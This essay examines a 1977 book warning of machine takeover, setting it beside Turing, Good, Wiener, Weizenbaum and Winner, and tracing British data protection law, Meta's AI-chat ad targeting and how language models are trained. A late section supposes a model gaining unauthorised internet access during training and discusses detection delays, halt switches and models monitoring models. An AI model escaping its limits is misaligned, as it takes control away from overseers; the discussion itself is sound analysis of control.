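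Will also complained that the book seemed "curiously dated" to American readers. George did not mention the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, or the home computers that it had made possible. Leaving out home computers is partly excusable, because he had probably planned the book by July 1976, when the Malaysian catalogue record appears to have been first created, and the first popular ready-assembled home computers, such as the Apple II, went on sale only in 1977. Leaving out the microprocessor is harder to excuse, because Intel had sold it since 1971. People outside America had noticed it too. Parks considered cheap computers, particularly microcomputers, to be part of the major advance in intelligent machines since about 1960.

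Will expected the home computer to change society far more deeply than the data bank would. He repeated a suggestion that home computers and terminals could bring about "full, participative democracy if used properly", and hoped that in five or ten years someone would write a book about how computers were increasing freedom.

This is a good reply to George in one respect. A data bank is dangerous largely because a few organisations own the computers and everybody else is only in the files. A person with her own computer can keep her own records and check the government's sums. But "if used properly" is a large condition, and George had already allowed that technology amplifies the best features of society too. A terminal also differs from a home computer because it connects the user to somebody else's computer. If people voted from home by terminal, the central computer would have to register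 who had voted, so that nobody voted twice. Unless its designers took care to keep the names apart from the votes, it would also hold a list of everyone's political opinions, the kind of record a blackmailer would want.

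## How does George's warning compare with others, and how has it held up?

The fear of machine takeover was more than a century old by 1977. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people destroy their machines for fear that they will evolve into their masters. Both Turing and Wiener mentioned Butler when they raised the possibility of takeover. But people who warned of it disagreed about how control would be lost, and this matters because machines that disobey call for different precautions from machines that obey too literally.

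### Machines that outgrow people

Turing gave a very short version of the warning in a talk of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. The machines would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip people. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He didn't explain how being cleverer would put them in charge, and George's argument has much the same gap.

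The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason for expecting the change to be sudden. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a mid-1960s essay, he imagined a machine that was better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

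Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next design is no harder, the successor needs 6 months, the one after that 3, and the endless series fits into two years. If each design is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes 12 months and progress stays steady. The explosion, which Good thought was certain, requires the difficulty to grow more slowly than the machines' abilities.

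George may not have used this argument. Will's review doesn't mention machines that improve on themselves. The publisher's blurb for *Man the Machine*, on *Books*, mentions machines that reproduce, but machines could reproduce without becoming more intelligent.

### Machines that obey and people who delegate

The danger Wiener described could come from a machine that is no cleverer than people and has no wishes of its own. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that because machines may act too fast for anyone to step in, people need to check beforehand that they have given the machine the goal they actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation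 of it".

An owner could fix this factory by adding a rule to stop when the warehouse is full. But he would probably think of the rule only after the first disaster, and Wiener was worried about machines whose owners wouldn't get a second attempt. He thought learning machines might one day decide when to fire nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games, and a machine might then win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

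This is a cybernetic argument, because it depends on feedback. A switch that stops the machine isn't enough if the operator doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he no longer senses the position of his body. Wiener also had evidence that machines could surprise their makers, since draughts programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

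People may also give up control willingly. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener suspected that some people admired machines because they could blame a machine for a terrible decision. An official who isn't sure whether to launch an attack might welcome a device that seems objective and that he can't fully understand.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this kind of surrender central to *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His program ELIZA had imitated conversation so well that some users thought it intelligent, which alarmed him. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but held that people ought not to give them such tasks, because even their correct answers would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

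Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that he distinguished deciding, which is calculation and can therefore be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things like emotion. At a parole hearing, for example, a program might calculate that a prisoner has a 10% chance of offending again, but somebody still has to choose whether that risk is low enough to let him go.

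The obvious objection is that human judges are often tired, hurried or prejudiced. If a program would keep fewer harmless people in prison, then refusing to use it means those people lose years of their lives. Weizenbaum's best answer is his 1972 argument that no human would any longer be responsible for the machine's output. A prisoner can appeal against a judge's reasons, but he can't do much to challenge a number that nobody present can explain. This is a good argument for having an accountable person in charge, though it doesn't show that she should ignore the number.

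Will had recommended Weizenbaum to readers who wanted a different view from George's. Weizenbaum also warned of danger, but the danger he described could arrive with quite stupid machines, before there were any clever enough for George's totalitarian AI.

### The debate of 1977

Many people had already said that technology was out of control when George published *Machine Takeover*. In the same year, the political theorist Langdon Winner published *Autonomous Technology*, a much longer book on loss of control. Winner (1977) collected such statements from the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and many others. Even Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had used the idea as a partial excuse for Nazi crimes.

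Winner found the idea that technology follows its own course "patently bizarre" on the surface, and he asked why so many intelligent people believed it. He put much of the blame on passivity. People build a system so that they can stop thinking about how it works, and eventually they adapt their lives to it. His model was Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which the creature starts out benign and its maker runs away from it. The disaster comes from Frankenstein's failure to plan any place for it among people. This is very close to George's complaint that society was changing "without our awareness", in the words of his publisher's catalogue description of the book.

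Winner also quoted Seymour Melman, a critic of the whole approach, who wrote about the Pentagon, "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman thought that blaming the machines distracted people from the officials who made the decisions. This objection weakens George's case less than those of most writers in Winner's collection, because George's first warning centred on human greed for power. Winner replied that a large enough system may have no such official, because each person handles a small part and has a reasonable excuse, so nobody is responsible for the result.

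### What was George's own?

Like Turing, George expected intelligent machines to take over, and like Weizenbaum and Winner, he feared that people would bring the loss of control on themselves. He worked in cybernetics, as Wiener did, but nothing in Will's review suggests that he addressed the problem of machines that follow instructions literally, even when the result isn't what people intended.

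George's original contribution may be combining data banks and artificial intelligence in one warning about freedom, but even this is uncertain. He was not the first to put both subjects in one book. Abbe Mowshowitz's *The Conquest of Will*, first published in 1976, has a chapter on privacy and surveillance and another on machine intelligence and human identity. In addition, Will describes George's data banks and his AI as separate parts of the argument. George's own contribution may instead be the claim that AI leads specifically to totalitarianism, made in a book that begins with the files a totalitarian government would want.

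It is hard to judge George's importance from later citations. Searches for the book's title turn up library catalogues, booksellers and Will's review, but no history of AI risk that cites it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, include a brief history of the idea that AI will transform or replace humanity. They name Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Kevin Warwick, who wrote *March of the Machines* (1997), but not George. They also leave out Turing and Wiener, who were influential, so George's absence doesn't show that he had no influence.

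### Data banks after 1977

The British government was already working on data banks when George's book came out. In 1972 a committee on privacy under Sir Kenneth Younger had found no evidence that private companies' computers were then a threat, according to a legal history excerpted in Inner Temple Library's *The 14th Edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2017). Warren and Dearnley's *Data protection legislation in the United Kingdom* (2005) describes how the committee still drew up ten principles for handling personal data, which influenced laws elsewhere in Europe. In March 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, reminded MPs that people could already see their credit records under a 1974 Act, according to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament.

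In July 1976 the government had appointed another committee, under Sir Norman Lindop, to advise on permanent safeguards for personal data on computers. It reported in July 1978, but a printing dispute delayed publication until December, according to The National Archives' *Data Protection Committee*. The committee wanted an authority with wide powers to draw up codes of practice for different parts of the economy.

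Rees's statement on publication, in Hansard (1978), was mostly about reassurance. He said that if the government didn't address the public's fears, people might resist computers, and jobs and prosperity might suffer. Warren and Dearnley describe a loss of momentum between 1979 and 1982, as Labour consulted further and the Conservatives objected to the extra bureaucracy. In January 1982 an MP was still complaining, in Hansard (1982), that with one exception people had no legal right to see the files kept on them.

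Parliament finally passed a Data Protection Act in July 1984. According to Personal Computer News, the government had rejected Lindop's approach and chosen compulsory registration, with a right for individuals to inspect their records and demand corrections. Trade was one of the main reasons. The Lords heard in 1983 that the bill was meant to satisfy a European convention so that British data processing firms could work freely in the European market (Hansard, 1983). George had blamed the danger largely on greed, but here commercial self-interest helped to produce the safeguard.

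The safeguard had odd gaps. The *Data Protection Act 1984* covered only personal information in a form that equipment could process automatically, which left out ordinary paper files. It covered opinions about a person but not the organisation's intentions towards him. An employee could ask to see a note on his employer's computer that called him a troublemaker, but he had no right to see one that said the firm planned to sack him in March. Hansard records an opposition speaker calling the bill inadequate and, because of one clause, dangerous.

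The known harm in these years was smaller than George's talk of blackmail would suggest. In April 1983 a minister told the Commons that there had been few reported cases of misuse of computer data in Britain, though he accepted the potential for abuse (Hansard, 1983). Austin, in *The Data Protection Act 1984*, contrasted "frightening Orwellian images" of data banks with the usually more mundane reality of banks, doctors and employers keeping records. This evidence counts against George, but less than it seems to, because blackmail victims have good reasons to keep quiet and people who don't know a file exists can't report its misuse.

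A recent case fits his warning about commercial manipulation better. In October 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements to show them. Meta gave the harmless example that someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. The change took effect that December, and users could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, such as health, religion and politics, to choose advertisements.

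Clerks or forms usually supplied the information in the data banks George knew. Meta's assistant collects it through conversation, and because the assistant is pleasant to talk to, people tell it things they would never put on a form. The same kind of technology can then analyse what they say. This connects George's two subjects more closely than he seems to have done himself. It still falls well short of totalitarian rule, because advertisers are trying to sell things and have no power of arrest. Meta also excluded Britain and the European Union when it introduced the change, which suggests that data protection law, though slow and patchy, had become a real restraint.

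### How engineers built intelligent machines

George's claim that machines could become intelligent has held up much better than his view that the missing step was to integrate existing components. By 2026 AI systems were proving mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, and Will's remark that George had wandered off base looks too dismissive. But engineers didn't build these systems by integrating the components of 1977.

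They got there mostly by training. The numbers stored in a language model are the strengths of the connections in a very large network of simple units, and they start out random. The training program gives the network a passage of text and checks what probability it gave the word that actually came next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6. The program then adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, so next time the probability might be 0.25 and the error about 1.4. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages of training reward the model for useful answers and successful actions.

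The units derive distantly from McCulloch and Pitts's switches, so George could fairly say that one important idea already existed. But nobody could choose billions of numbers by hand, the way a person can set up a net of two units. The method for adjusting them all efficiently became widely known among researchers only in the 1980s, and the design behind modern language models dates from 2017.

Computing power was missing too. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1977, could do at most about 160 million a second. Even with the complete training method and all the text, the Cray-1 would have needed about 60 million years.

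One defence of George is that integration did matter in the end. Engineers have connected trained networks to cameras, web browsers and robot arms, much as Parks described in 1977, and these connections are a large part of what lets the networks act in the world. A weaker defence relies on the words "in principle", which Will included in his summary. Read that way, the claim is nearly empty, since the components of a Moon rocket also existed in principle in 1900.

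Half of George's book was about the growing stores of information on computers. He feared what people would do with the data, but apparently didn't foresee that it would also be the missing ingredient in building the machines, because the networks needed huge amounts of it to learn from. Most of the training text came from books and web pages rather than confidential files, but it included a great deal about individuals.

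### If a model escaped its limits

A laboratory could lose control of a model long before the model controlled anything important. Suppose engineers are training a model on computers that should have no internet connection, and discover that the model has gained limited access. They stop the work for a week or two and close the gap. They also use other models to test the barriers, and install a switch that can halt any model within a minute of an order.

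An escape of this kind would make George's worry about control reasonable and would also fit Wiener's. The minute starts only when somebody gives the order, so if the staff take two hours to notice a problem, the model has two hours and one minute. Nearly all of that delay comes from missing information. Using models to test the barriers may shorten it, but that means relying on machines to supervise machines, which is risky if the supervisors share the same faults.

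The escape would not be a takeover or anything close to one. Limited internet access isn't power over money, food or weapons, and the escape alone wouldn't show that the model had a goal of gaining power or any plan to keep its access. But a successful pause inside one company would be little evidence of whether people could withdraw a system that hospitals, banks and ministries had come to depend on, since they might know how to switch it off and still be unable to do without it.

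### Will's home computer

Will was right in his own forecast that the microprocessor would change society profoundly, and George's failure to mention it looks worse each year. In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published *Technologies of Freedom*, which was something like the book Will had hoped for, although Pool thought that electronic communication would favour freedom only if governments didn't regulate it as tightly as broadcasting.

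But Will treated the home computer as a rival to the data bank, and it became a source of the data bank's information. Most people now use their computers and phones largely as terminals to machines that companies own. These devices help people read, publish and organise protests, but they also send out a record of what their users read and where they go. Meta can collect a billion people's conversations because people type them on these devices.

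The "full, participative democracy" has not arrived either. Estonia has come closer than most countries to voting from home, but its voters still elect a parliament to make decisions for them. Estonia introduced online voting nationally in 2005, and its system separates each voter's identity from the vote before counting, which deals with the danger of a central list of political opinions. In the 2023 parliamentary election, just over half of voters cast their ballots online. Turnout was about 64%, compared with 62% in 2007, the first parliamentary election with online voting.
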